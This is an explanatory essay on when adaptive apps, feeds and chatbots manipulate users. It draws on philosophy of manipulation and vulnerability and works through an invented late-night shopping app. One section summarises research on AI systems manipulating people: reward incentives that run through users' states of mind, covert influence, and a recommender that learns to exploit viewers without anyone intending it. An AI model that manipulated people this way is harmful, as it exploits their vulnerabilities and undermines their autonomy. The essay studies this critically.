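# Manipulation by adaptive digital environments: vulnerability, trust and the autonomy of users

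## How adaptive digital environments work and why they raise the question of manipulation

Adaptive digital environments are apps, feeds, online shops and chatbots that measure how each user responds and use the results to decide what to show next. For example, a shopping site reorders its product page for each visitor, a language app chooses which reminder to send each day, and a social network ranks the day's posts. Shopkeepers and advertisers have always arranged the settings in which people choose, but these systems adjust the setting for each person and keep whatever brings the response their owners want.

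Scholars have argued for some twenty years over when this amounts to manipulation. In *The Ethical Issues of Social Media Companies and the Attention Economy*, McCann, O'Brolchain and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 works on social media companies funded by advertising. The largest group, 40 works, dealt with threats to users' autonomy, and 21 of those concerned manipulation. These counts reflect what scholars worry about, not how often manipulation happens, which is harder to determine.

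### The cafeteria

The standard example comes from *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In its introduction, Carolyn, who runs the food services of a large city school system, tries out different arrangements of the same dishes. Some schools put the desserts first and others put them last; some have French fries at eye level and others carrot sticks. In the story, consumption of many items goes up or down by as much as 25 percent. Thaler and Sunstein invented Carolyn and the figure, so the 25 percent is an illustration rather than evidence. *Choice Architecture* (2012), a later chapter they wrote with John Balz, presents the case openly as hypothetical.

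Thaler and Sunstein call Carolyn a choice architect. The choice architecture she arranges consists of which options appear, when, in what order and with what description. She could arrange the food for the children's health, for profit, or for the supplier who pays the largest bribe. She could also try to copy what the children would pick on their own, but her experiment undermines that idea, since what they pick depends on the order. She cannot avoid choosing an arrangement, because the food has to go somewhere.

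Every layout influences people, so a critic cannot object to an app merely because it influences its users. The objection has to concern how the influence works or whose goals it serves.

In the 2019 conference paper *Invisible Influence*, Daniel Susser asks what would happen if a cafeteria were arranged differently for each person who came in. A school could hardly do this, but websites and apps do it routinely. Susser calls the result an adaptive choice architecture, which a system rebuilds for each user from data about that user. Interfaces that adjust to their users date back to the late 1990s, but according to Susser, companies now hold more information about each person and have better tools to analyse it.

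### How the system learns from each user

An adaptive digital environment rebuilds itself in a loop. The system measures something about the user and the situation, estimates how the user is likely to respond to each option, chooses what to show, records what the user does, and updates its estimates before the next round.

Rath, Stiegler and colleagues (2026), in *Designing for the Next Click*, describe such a loop at the US retailer Target, where they work. It determines which rows of suggested products appear on pages that shoppers reach from search engines and social media. Most of these visitors have not logged in, so the system has little data about them. It uses the product's category, brand and relative price, whether it is on sale, and whether the visitor has recently viewed, bought or put in the cart this product or others like it. The algorithm uses these facts to score each of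 18 possible rows, then displays the top seven in order. A click on a row counts as 1 and no click as 0. Engineers retrain the model every day on the latest records.

The score adds the predicted reward, here a click, to a bonus that is larger when the algorithm has fewer records of that row in similar circumstances. The bonus keeps the system trying options whose value is still uncertain; otherwise, an early run of luck could fix a mediocre layout in place permanently. Engineers call this type of algorithm a contextual bandit, by analogy with a gambler who must find out which slot machine pays best by playing them. The context is whatever the system has measured, and it allows the best option to differ from one kind of user to another.

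In a live test of almost two weeks, the adaptive pages drew 4.9 percent more clicks on the web than pages with a fixed order, and 2.4 percent more in the app. Purchases also rose. The algorithm moved "Users also Viewed" to the top more often and "Best Selling New Arrivals" less often. Such a system predicts how many clicks a user will make, and it can act on that prediction without anyone knowing why the user clicks or what they hope or feel.

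Other systems record different kinds of user behavior. Duolingo, the language-learning company, has published records of 200 million practice reminders, each with the template it used and whether the learner responded within two hours. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that sellers can track mouse movements, location and the items people leave unbought in their carts, and use this data to tailor prices. A video feed can time how long a viewer pauses on each clip. Any of these systems can also record the time of day. Chatbots have the richest material, because users type what they want and what troubles them in their own words.

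The reward is the response that the owner has set the system to increase. A shop may reward sales. The owner of a feed funded by advertising has reason to reward time spent on it, and the developer of a chatbot may reward high ratings from users. Often the reward is a stand-in for the owner's real goal, which is reached too late or too rarely for the system to learn from it.

An adaptive system can greatly increase how often people respond to its messages while barely changing how often they buy. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (2026) reports a trial by Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, who work for Aampe, the company that sells the system tested. The system chose the wording, hour and channel of messages to 8.8 million lapsed users of a delivery app, and its reward combined app opens, signs of intent and conversions (purchases and similar final steps). During the first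 four months, days on which people opened the app straight from a notification rose by 65.3 percent relative to a control group, while days with a conversion rose by 0.3 percent. Over the next seven months, with no marketers managing the system, the lift in conversions was 0.2 percent with a margin of error of 0.27, so there may have been no effect.

*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a marketplace whose engineers rewarded a same-day signal when choosing among about five push messages. The signal looked sensible because users who gave it were also more likely to convert. But across the messages, its correlation with conversion was about −0.8, so the messages that did best on the signal tended to convert worst. Anyone who judges an adaptive system therefore needs to find out which number it maximises, because even a sincere description of its purpose from the owner will not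 settle that.

### Nudges that follow the user

Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of choice architecture that predictably changes people's behaviour without removing any options or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also take little effort or money to avoid. Placing fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because a ban removes an option.

In *'Hypernudge'*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) coined that word for nudging that runs on live data. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Neither forces the driver to do anything, and a driver who will put up with the jolt can take the hump at full speed. But when a driver ignores a direction from Google Maps, it calculates a new one from the car's new position and the current traffic. Yeung traces the feedback in three directions. The person's surroundings change in response to what they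 do; the data go back to the company, which can put them to other uses; and trends across all users change what each of them sees.

In *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, Mills (2022) reserves the term "hypernudge" for a system of nudges that change over time and in response to feedback. Personalisation alone is not enough. One programme texted American high-school students about their applications for financial aid and varied the message with each student's progress. A short script was enough to do this, and Mills does not count it as a hypernudge. Mills also develops a point that Yeung only touches on, which is that a hypernudge continues after a person declines. When a user ignores a suggestion, a feed offers another, whereas a speed hump has no further effect on a driver who ignored it.

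Hypernudges may not meet the requirement that a nudge be easy to avoid. A user can easily dismiss each prompt, but stopping the whole series may mean leaving the service altogether and leaving behind any friends or records on it. Thaler and Sunstein's defence of nudging relies heavily on easy exit, so it does not extend to hypernudges without further argument.

Yeung also calls hypernudges "extremely powerful and potent", a claim that calls for some caution. The gains at Target were in single figures, and those in purchases from the delivery app were close to zero. However, both trials compared an adaptive arrangement with one that professionals had designed, so they measured only what adaptation adds, not the whole influence of the page or the message. They also reported averages, and a small average can hide a large effect on a few people.

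### Habit and autonomy

People who use a tool often enough stop noticing it. Susser illustrates this with the philosopher Martin Heidegger's example of someone hammering, who attends to the nail and looks at the hammer only when it fails. Similarly, a practised user of an app pays attention to the messages, prices and pictures, and thinks about the app itself mainly when it loads too slowly. Designers aim for this because an interface that keeps distracting users is a nuisance. But it also means that the arrangement of the options can change without the user thinking about it.

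Susser's example is Uber, as described by Ryan Calo and the sociologist Alex Rosenblat. The company had shown its drivers coloured maps of demand with exact figures for the extra pay in each area. In October 2015 it removed the figures but kept the colours. Drivers who had learned to head for the red zones still saw them, but without a definite rate of extra pay.

Adaptive systems may work even when people notice them. Mills cites several experiments in which nudges still worked after people had been told about them, but knew of no such experiment on hypernudges. Most people presumably understand that a shop wants to sell, but they can rarely work out how what they tapped yesterday led to what they see today.

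This matters morally because it bears on autonomy, the capacity to decide for reasons that one understands and would endorse as one's own. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adopt two conditions for autonomy from philosophy. The competency condition requires that a person can think a choice through, form an intention and act on it. The authenticity condition requires that the person would, on reflection, recognise the motives behind the choice as their own. Critics reply that hardly anyone decides like this, since people act from habit and feeling. Susser and colleagues accept habit and feeling as part of deliberation and require only that people could endorse their motives if they stopped to reflect, so even a routine purchase can meet the standard.

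### A shopping app

The following sections use one invented example. A shopping app has 10,000 users and can send each of them one of two messages. The first is a plain reminder of the items in the user's basket. The second is a pressing message, sent late at night, to buy before it is too late. The app learns which message to send to whom. It tracks when each user is active and what they have looked at, and estimates how likely each message is to bring a sale. It then sends one, records whether the user buys, and adjusts its estimates for that user and for others with a similar record.

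Every part of this has a counterpart in commercial practice. The system in Jeunen and colleagues' trial chose both the content and the hour of its messages. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) lists false urgency among the risks when language models write notifications for food delivery. *Hi, it's Duo*, Duolingo's post about the system that picks each learner's reminder, assumes that most people have swiped a reminder away and "probably felt a bit guilty".

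Suppose that the late-night message does bring more sales from some of the 10,000. They may be night workers who are glad of a prompt at that hour, or people who buy when they are tired and regret it in the morning. The app's records look the same in both cases: a message, then a purchase. To tell the cases apart, and to decide what to do about them, a judge of the app has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

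1. Does the late-night message persuade its readers, by giving them reasons they can assess, or does it manipulate them?
2. Which weaknesses in its users can the app reach, given the data it holds and the messages it can send?
3. Will its learning lead it to exploit those weaknesses, even if nobody at the company intends it?
4. What test would show that this is happening, and how much it changes what people do?
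5. Has the app harmed its users' autonomy, and how can anyone tell if months of messages have changed what they want?
6. Do users have good grounds to trust the app, beyond counting on it to work?
7. Which changes to the reward, the data or the messages would make it manipulate less, and what would they cost?
8. What does the law already forbid or require?

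## Telling manipulation from persuasion

The shopping app's late-night message urges people to buy before it is too late. Whether it persuades or manipulates them depends on what manipulation is, and scholars disagree about that. *Dual manipulation of individuals by non-invasive intelligent technologies and its risk governance* (Wang, October 2026) found no consensus on how to define manipulation by algorithms.

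Most definitions of manipulation start from rational persuasion, which means offering someone reasons and evidence they can assess. They differ on when influence that falls short of this counts as manipulation.

### Coercion, deception and nudging

Two questions help to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion: whether the influencer changes the target's options or only how the target sees them, and whether the target still has an acceptable alternative. Zardiashvili (2024), in *Power and dignity*, applies these questions to a teacher who wants students to come to class during the Covid-19 pandemic instead of joining online. If the teacher argues that discussion flows better in the room, or promises chocolate cake, the students can still stay at home, so this is persuasion. If the university starts marking everyone online as absent, staying at home is no longer an acceptable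 option, and the students face coercion. If the teacher falsely claims that the university has such a rule, the students' real options stay the same and only their beliefs about them change. Zardiashvili counts this as deception, and therefore as manipulation.

The shopping app does not coerce anyone, since users can ignore the message and buy in the morning or never. But it may deceive them. If the goods will still be available tomorrow at the same price, "before it is too late" is false, and the message is manipulative under almost any definition. Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because planting a false belief is one way to steer someone covertly. A manipulator can also work on desires, emotions or habits of thought. Manipulators can even use the truth, for example by telling a nervous traveller about several real, recent plane crashes to keep them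 off a flight.

Only some nudges are manipulative. Susser and colleagues do not think a nutrition label manipulates anyone, because it helps people slow down and decide. They find it plausible that placing healthy food at eye level is manipulative, because it works outside people's awareness and relies on a bias, though they add that the benefit may justify it.

A deliberate influence can be manipulative even when some influence is unavoidable. Some defenders of nudging disagree, arguing that because a cafeteria has to put something at eye level, choosing what to put there cannot be manipulative. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Robert Noggle answers with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another. Jones uses the crowding to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes,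 and the fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse him. The example does not show that every deliberate arrangement is manipulative, so we still need a criterion for identifying the ones that are.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a vulnerability, in a way the person does not notice and could not easily notice if they tried. This fits how people react when they discover they have been manipulated. They feel played and realise they did not understand their own motives at the time. The definition also distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which usually happen in the open. Someone who knows about an influence can allow for it when deciding, as shoppers do with a salesman's enthusiasm.

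An action can go unnoticed without being manipulative, as when a nurse does something during an operation that the patient never notices. Susser and colleagues can accept this, since the nurse exploits no weakness in the patient's decision-making.

The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulative influence need not be hidden. He borrows a case from Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and tells her repeatedly that she will make her parents sick with fear. He knows this will make her feel guilty, and she cancels. Everyone can see what Mike is doing, and it still looks like manipulation. Klenk adds a digital case. Zaire works in online marketing and understands targeted advertising well. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She recognises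 the tactic and tries to ignore it, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

Susser and colleagues suspect that an open guilt trip is usually one that someone tried and failed to hide. That may be true of many guilt trips, but Mike has no reason to hide anything, because he thinks Janice ought to feel guilty.

Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. Under the definition, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride has not manipulated the buyer if the buyer sees through it, even though the salesman would have done the same to a more gullible customer. Klenk fears that this makes victims responsible for preventing manipulation, and that governments will then educate the public when they should restrain companies. Susser and colleagues partly answer the objection by saying that attempted covertness is what matters, so someone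 who is caught has tried to manipulate and failed. This is good enough for judging an app, because an app that tries the same trick on 10,000 people is open to criticism even if half of them spot it. But the answer does not cover Mike's case, because he did not try to conceal anything.

### Bypassing reason

On another view, which Susser and colleagues associate with the philosopher Allen Wood, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason. This fits the contrast with persuasion, which appeals to reason, and explains why subliminal advertising would be a clear case of manipulation if it worked as well as people imagine.

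It is hard to say what "getting round" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses several readings. If the influence has to bypass deliberation altogether, hardly anything counts as manipulation, because people who give in to nagging, flattery or guilt have usually thought about what they are doing. A definition that only requires something non-rational to enter the deliberation covers far too much. A gruesome photograph on a cigarette packet may tell smokers nothing new, and an applicant who wears a suit to an interview gives the employer little evidence about what they are like on other days, but few people would accuse either the health ministry or the applicant of manipulation.

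A broader idea of reason could include fitting emotions, such as fear of lung cancer. But applying it would require deciding which emotional appeals are fitting, which is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats manipulation as a matter of degree. His 2016 definition, which Klenk quotes, counts an action as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to the person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This is useful for the shopping app, because the late-night message can be more manipulative than the plain reminder without either being an extreme case. But the definition does not specify how much reflection is sufficient for a given choice, and buying socks calls for less than taking out a loan. Klenk objects that the definition relies on an unstated theory of proper influence, and that many innocent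 influences are not meant to engage deliberation at all.

Sunstein has since become more doubtful about definitions. In a 2025 book, which the Stanford entry summarises, he questions whether any precise definition can capture the everyday concept of manipulation. He proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, which needs only an approximate definition that picks out the forms governments should regulate. This approach is sensible for a legislature, but it gives less guidance to someone who has to decide whether an unfamiliar practice is one of those forms.

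### Trickery and pressure

Noggle proposed a more specific fault in a 1996 paper. He argued that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make someone's fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention falls short when a person dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in all these ways, leaving him with false beliefs, unwarranted suspicion and disproportionate jealousy. The account also seems to handle the cigarette packet well, since fear is a fitting response to a real danger.

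Noggle's original account judged influence by the manipulator's own standards, by analogy with lying, which depends on what the liar believes. Others prefer an objective standard. The choice matters in Mike's case: he sincerely thinks that Janice ought to feel terrible, so he is not tricking her by his own standard, but he may be by an objective one. It matters even more for software. A learning algorithm has no opinion about which emotions suit a situation, so it could never be a manipulator on Noggle's original account.

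Pressure is a harder problem for this account. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk gives the example of Mark, who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the meal he has cooked. She need not believe anything false. Klenk also describes a politician who does not care about the environment but wins office by giving voters good arguments for protecting it. Klenk considers this manipulation without trickery, because the voters reason correctly from good evidence. This example is less convincing than Mark's, because if the politician lets the voters think she cares about the environment, they have a false belief that matters when they are choosing someone to act for them.

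Other philosophers therefore define some manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing on medical consent in 1986, described a patient who is not convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because the doctor will be upset if he refuses. He could say no, but it would be awkward. This definition covers Mark and Mike, as well as an app that sends the same request every evening until the user gives in.

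Not all manipulation involves pressure. Someone who manipulates you by drawing your attention away from the small print, for example, puts no pressure on you. Klenk also points out in *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024) that some influence is neither persuasion nor coercion but isn't manipulation either, such as an applicant dressing well. For these reasons, most writers on pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

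The simplest repair is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle observed that each captures only some of the clear cases, and looked for what they have in common. His answer, developed in a 2025 book, is that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure gets people to act against their better judgement, as when someone decides to refuse and then gives in to stop the nagging. The account fits nagging better than it fits Janice's case. She might sensibly conclude that a weekend in New York is not worth her parents' distress, and Mike would then have pressured her without causing either kind of mistake.

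### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk's own proposal defines manipulation by two conditions, which are together necessary and sufficient. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they may have for doing so.

A method reveals reasons if it helps people recognise the reasons they have and so makes them more likely to act on those reasons. An argument can do this, but so can a picture or a display of feeling. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk suggests testing for carelessness by asking whether the influencer would have chosen another method if this one had not revealed any reasons. Persuaders would, because they want people to change their minds for a reason, whereas manipulators would keep any method that worked. Klenk compares manipulators to bullshitters in the philosopher Harry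 Frankfurt's sense, who may say true things but do not care whether they are true.

This description covers guilt trips, blackmail, misdirection and the cafeteria. The cafeteria manager may care deeply about the children's health and still not care whether they understand why they should eat a carrot. Klenk does not think manipulation is wrong by definition, and holds that parents often manipulate small children permissibly. Klenk later renamed the fault "indifference" because "carelessness" suggested laziness, and many manipulators choose their methods with great care.

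An applicant who wears a suit appears to meet both of the account's conditions for manipulation. The applicant wears it because it will make a good impression, and would presumably wear it whether or not it revealed anything relevant. Klenk agrees elsewhere that this is not manipulation, so the account may be too broad.

Advertising makes the difficulty more serious. Klenk says that a marketer can put up a poster explaining the real benefits of a medicine without caring about the ultimate goals of everyone who walks past, as long as the marketer cares that the poster informs them. But a marketer might try out a jingle, a celebrity and a list of facts, and use the facts because they sell best. By Klenk's test this marketer is a manipulator, even though the poster gives its readers only relevant information. The shopping app chooses its messages in the same way.

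### Six cases

The criteria are easier to compare when applied to the same cases. Four have already come up: healthy food at eye level, Mike's open guilt trip, the unnoticed nurse and a purely informative advertisement. Susser and colleagues' example of the last is a banner on a health website with a doctor's contact details.

They also describe a less innocent version, in which the doctor is a psychiatrist and the advertisement appears only to people the system flags as possibly depressed, at the times of day when it predicts they will feel worst. In the remaining case, a fitness app detects a drop in a user's daily steps and responds with a paid advertisement for running shoes that looks like one of its usual health tips.

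Susser and colleagues judge four of the cases themselves, and Klenk judges those of the food, the guilt trip and the nurse. The other entries in the table come from applying each definition to the facts as described. "Trickery" refers to Noggle's 1996 account, and "Insufficient reflection" to Sunstein's 2016 definition.

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure | Carelessness | Insufficient reflection |
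|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy food at eye level | Plausibly | Yes, on a loose reading | Disputed | No | Yes | To some degree |
| Open guilt trip | No, at most an attempt | Yes, on a loose reading | Only by an objective standard | Yes | Yes | To some degree |
| Unnoticed nurse | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Fitness app's disguised advertisement | Yes | Yes, on a loose reading | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
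| Psychiatrist's advertisement at the worst hour | Yes | Yes, on a loose reading | Unclear | No | Yes, if chosen only because it works | Probably |
| Purely informative advertisement | No | No | No | No | Yes, if chosen only because it works | No |

The fitness app's advertisement comes closest to unanimous condemnation because it is disguised as advice, and users are less wary of advice than of a sales pitch. Susser and colleagues make the same complaint about "native advertising", which imitates the ordinary posts around it. If the app labelled the advertisement clearly, the case would be much harder to judge and would resemble the psychiatrist's.

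That case is difficult because the message may be true and even useful, since a depressed person does have a reason to see a psychiatrist. But the system chose the hour because the person is then least able to weigh the offer, and that is troubling. Whether this counts as trickery depends on whether despair distorts the person's view of the offer or only makes a real need more vivid. The late-night shopping message raises the same problem, though less is at stake and the message is harder to justify.

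Anyone who thinks manipulation has to be hidden will worry about the food and excuse Mike's guilt trip, while anyone who thinks of it as pressure will do the reverse. Neither case involves bad motives, which suggests that the disagreement is about the method.

### When nobody meant to manipulate

Someone at the shopping company wrote the pressing message, but the algorithm learned from sales data to send it to tired people, without anyone deciding that it should. If manipulation requires intent, it is unclear whether anyone has manipulated these users.

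Susser and colleagues include intention in their definition, and Zardiashvili states that manipulation is always intentional. Without this requirement, it is hard to distinguish manipulation from the many accidental influences on people's choices, or to say who is to blame. But the requirement also rewards ignorance. If a company asks its staff to find out when customers are weakest, that counts as manipulation. The company can avoid the charge by letting software find out and taking care not to look.

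In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson argue that manipulation can occur without intent. They imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to show people videos and advertisements that interest them, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After training, it shows American users of all political views extreme right-wing videos that call for insurrection, paired with advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise, while others are horrified but cannot stop watching. The engineer foresaw none of this. Pepp and colleagues conclude that the algorithm manipulates people but the engineer does not.

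The paper uses another example to show why the definition can't simply drop intention. Daniel has been sober for three months and has left a relationship that revolved around drinking. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and a craving overwhelms him. The stranger has affected Daniel's desires without engaging his reason, but has obviously not manipulated him.

So they also require that the behaviour tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and occurs partly because it has this tendency. The effect on Daniel is not why the stranger looks that way, whereas the algorithm shows the videos because they get people to watch more than they would rationally choose to.

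In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) also replaces intention, here with function. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, and YouTube's "watch next" feature has the function of keeping viewers, whatever their designers intended. Such a system manipulates if the aim of revealing reasons does not help explain what it shows. Klenk reached a similar conclusion in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, arguing that an injustice explains manipulated behaviour and that injustice does not require anyone's intention.

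The two accounts lead to different conclusions about the shopping app. The app sends both the plain reminder of what is in the basket and the pressing message because they bring in sales, and it would drop either one if the other sold better. For Klenk, the reminder is therefore as manipulative as the pressing message, even though it may be less harmful. Pepp and colleagues can treat the two differently. The reminder presumably works by reminding people, which does not bypass anything. The pressing message may work that way on night workers and quite differently on people who are exhausted. Klenk acknowledges the danger of calling too many systems manipulative, such as generative AI. The danger is acute for adaptive systems in general, because nearly all of them choose what to show by its measured effect, so Klenk's criterion would cover nearly all of them and would not help anyone pick out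 the bad ones.

However, applying Pepp and colleagues' condition requires more evidence. The app's records can show that it sends the late-night message because of earlier purchases, but not what led people to make those purchases.

Some systems may have no single manipulator. In Jongepier and Klenk's collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that manipulation through the pursuit of engagement emerges from many contributions, as collective action does, and that nobody can trace it to one agent's intention.

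### Four dimensions for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four dimensions along which definitions of manipulation vary (incentive, intent, covertness and harm). It explains what goes wrong if a definition includes or omits each one, and does not settle on a single definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases the reward it receives in training. One way to find such incentives is to draw a diagram with arrows from the system's actions to the things they affect, and from those to the reward. If a path from action to reward runs through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state. The shopping app has such a path, because its message makes the user feel hurried, the hurried user buys, and the purchase counts as reward.

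An incentive does not prove manipulation. The system may have too little data to discover the tactic, or too little power over users for it to work. A system can also behave manipulatively without being rewarded for it, as when a language model has learned the tactic from novels and internet posts. Many good systems also have such incentives. For example, software that chooses the order of mathematics exercises is supposed to change what students believe.

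Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand its behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves its objective. This does not require consciousness or guilt, and they insist that designers remain responsible. The condition is meant to exclude flukes. If a system trying out actions happens to do something covert and harmful once, and never repeats it, calling that manipulation seems too strict, even if the action would have served the system's objective.

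This distinction suits a contextual bandit well, because the algorithm has to experiment. The first time the shopping app sends someone the late-night message, it may only be collecting data, but by the hundredth time it sends the message because tired people buy. Intent is harder to measure in more complicated systems. Carroll and colleagues discuss changing how the world responds to a system's actions and checking whether the system adapts. For example, if tired users stopped responding to this message, a researcher could check whether the app found another that worked on them. Nobody has yet established how much adaptation of this kind amounts to intent.

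Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. But open pressure fits neither description. Zaire knew what the baby advertisements were doing and did not assent, so she was not persuaded. She was not coerced either, because she kept all her options, and coercion leaves a person only one acceptable choice, according to the definition from Wood that Carroll and colleagues report.

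It is also unclear what users must know for influence not to be covert. A user might be unaware that any system is choosing the messages, or know this but not how it chooses, or know both but not how engineers trained it. Asking users is unreliable because they can be mistaken, and the question itself may prompt them to say they noticed something.

Harm is the reason to define manipulation, but it is a poor test for it. Assessing harm requires comparing how people are with how they would have been without the system, and there is no neutral way to choose that comparison. For a news feed, the alternative could be the same posts in chronological order, a rival's feed or no feed. Assessing harm also requires deciding which changes are for the worse. Making harm a requirement would rule out well-meant manipulation by definition, while ignoring harm would make it hard to explain what is wrong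 with the shopping app but not with the mathematics software.

Distinguishing incentives, intent, covertness and harm is useful because each calls for different evidence. An engineer can look for incentives before anyone has used the system. Evidence of intent comes from how the system behaves over time, evidence of covertness from what users understand, and evidence of harm from what happens to them.

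### An order of questions

Barnhill, who supplied the case of Janice and Mike, doubts that philosophers help much by arguing over whether a practice is "really" manipulation. In her chapter of the Jongepier and Klenk collection, she recommends identifying which feature of an influence prompts the complaint, then asking whether that feature is a problem. The questions below follow this approach, starting with the easier ones.

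1. Can the user refuse at an acceptable cost? If not, the complaint is coercion.
2. Does the message say or imply anything false, including about who sent it? If it is designed to mislead, this is deception, and nearly every account will call it manipulation.
3. Does the message give users a reason that they can assess, and would it work about as well on someone who was rested, calm and aware of how the system chose it? If so, it persuades.
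4. If it would not, what does it work on instead? The answer might be tiredness, guilt, a habit or the wish to stop the nagging.
5. Does the system keep sending the message because it works in that way? If it does, the effect is no accident, even if nobody planned it.
6. Who knew about this, or should have checked? This decides who is responsible, and a judge can leave it open while answering the other five.

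If the shopping app's offer does not really expire, the second question is enough to decide the case. If the price does go up at midnight, the message gives a genuine reason to buy, and the answer depends on the third question. The message has persuaded a night worker who, knowing how the app works, would have bought the same thing at noon, but the same words at the same hour may have manipulated someone who would not have bought it after a night's sleep. A judge may therefore have to give different answers for different groups of users.

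Not everyone will accept this order. Those who require intent will want the sixth question answered before they call anything manipulation, and will describe an unplanned effect as a defect or as negligence. Those who require covertness will not accept nagging or an open guilt trip as an answer to the fourth. The cafeteria also remains in dispute, since children who understood why the carrots were at eye level might or might not keep taking them, and the manager means well either way. Klenk disagrees most, holding that a message can pass the third question and still be manipulative if the system chose it only because it sells. On that view, withdrawing the late-night message would not be enough. The company would have to change how the app chooses messages, so that the choice depends partly on whether a message helps users see their reasons.

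## Finding the vulnerabilities that a system can use

If the late-night message influences the user through something other than reasons, anyone judging the app has to find out what that is. It is called a vulnerability, meaning a trait, state or circumstance that makes a person easier to influence against their own interests or judgement. Examples include being tired at midnight, being fifteen, being in debt and having just lost a job. In *Making Vulnerability*, Tseng (2025) recommends starting from vulnerability instead of autonomy when arguing for legal intervention, because vulnerability is already accepted in law as something that deserves a response.

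### Vulnerable to whom

The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), held that a person is always vulnerable to a particular agent and with respect to a particular interest. A user of the shopping app is vulnerable to the shop because it could lead her to spend money she did not mean to spend. She may not be vulnerable in this way to her bank, which writes to her once a month. Because the shop's choices can damage her interest, it has a duty to protect that interest, even if it has promised her nothing. The duty grows with the damage the shop could do. Goodin thought that most duties arise this way, including those of parents to children. He also thought the risk of exploitation was greatest where one party controls something that the other needs and cannot get elsewhere.

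Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012), in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, accept much of this, but they follow the philosopher Eva Kittay in thinking that it matters how someone became vulnerable. For Goodin it doesn't, since the duty falls on whoever is able to help. A shop whose customer is already sleepless is in a different position from one that has kept her awake with notifications, even if either could help her by not messaging her. They also object that Goodin's principle protects people without helping them decide for themselves, so it can become an excuse for deciding on their behalf.

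One account divides vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body, needs and feelings, and from depending on other people. Everyone has it, though age, illness and disability can increase it. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances and may be brief or lasting. A family displaced by a flood may recover within weeks if they are insured and live in a rich country, but may never recover in a poor one. Pathogenic vulnerability arises when a relationship or policy makes someone's vulnerability worse, as when a carer abuses a disabled person, or when a measure meant to protect people leaves them with less control over their lives.

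A shopper's fatigue is an inherent vulnerability, and the month of night shifts behind it is a situational one. A safeguard can also become a pathogenic vulnerability. For example, a shop might offer a spending limit to customers who worry that they buy too much, then use the list of those who sign up to decide whom to pressure into buying.

Rogers and colleagues add that inherent and situational vulnerabilities may be dispositional (they could take effect) or occurrent (they are taking effect now). Everyone is dispositionally vulnerable to hunger, but most people in rich countries have enough to eat today.

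### What the platform adds

*Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) applies this distinction to companies that have worked out which appeals are likely to succeed with each customer. Those customers are dispositionally vulnerable even if the company has not yet used the information, so one can ask whether it should hold such information at all.

On their account, digital vulnerability lies in the relation between user and platform. It is architectural, because the company controls the page and can keep experimenting until it finds what people respond to. It is relational, because the longer users stay, the more the company learns about them and the harder it is for them to leave a service they are used to. It also depends on data, so privacy helps protect users. One of their examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around to catch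 virtual creatures. The developer, Niantic, collects each player's location and a detailed record of play. It decides which creatures appear, and it can time special events and discounts to sell the items that players use to catch or hatch them. A player who spends too much on these items may show no weakness elsewhere.

Technical knowledge gives limited protection. Helberger and colleagues cite documents from a US lawsuit indicating that even Google employees who helped design the company's privacy settings often didn't understand those settings.

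They also write that vulnerabilities "are the product of digital consumer markets". This is too broad, since grief, debt and dementia made people vulnerable before digital markets existed. They also do not measure how much more people spend because of Niantic's adjustments. But their account corrects a natural mistake, because a judge who asks only which users are old, ill or very young will miss any vulnerabilities the service itself has created.

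### Shared biases and individual weaknesses

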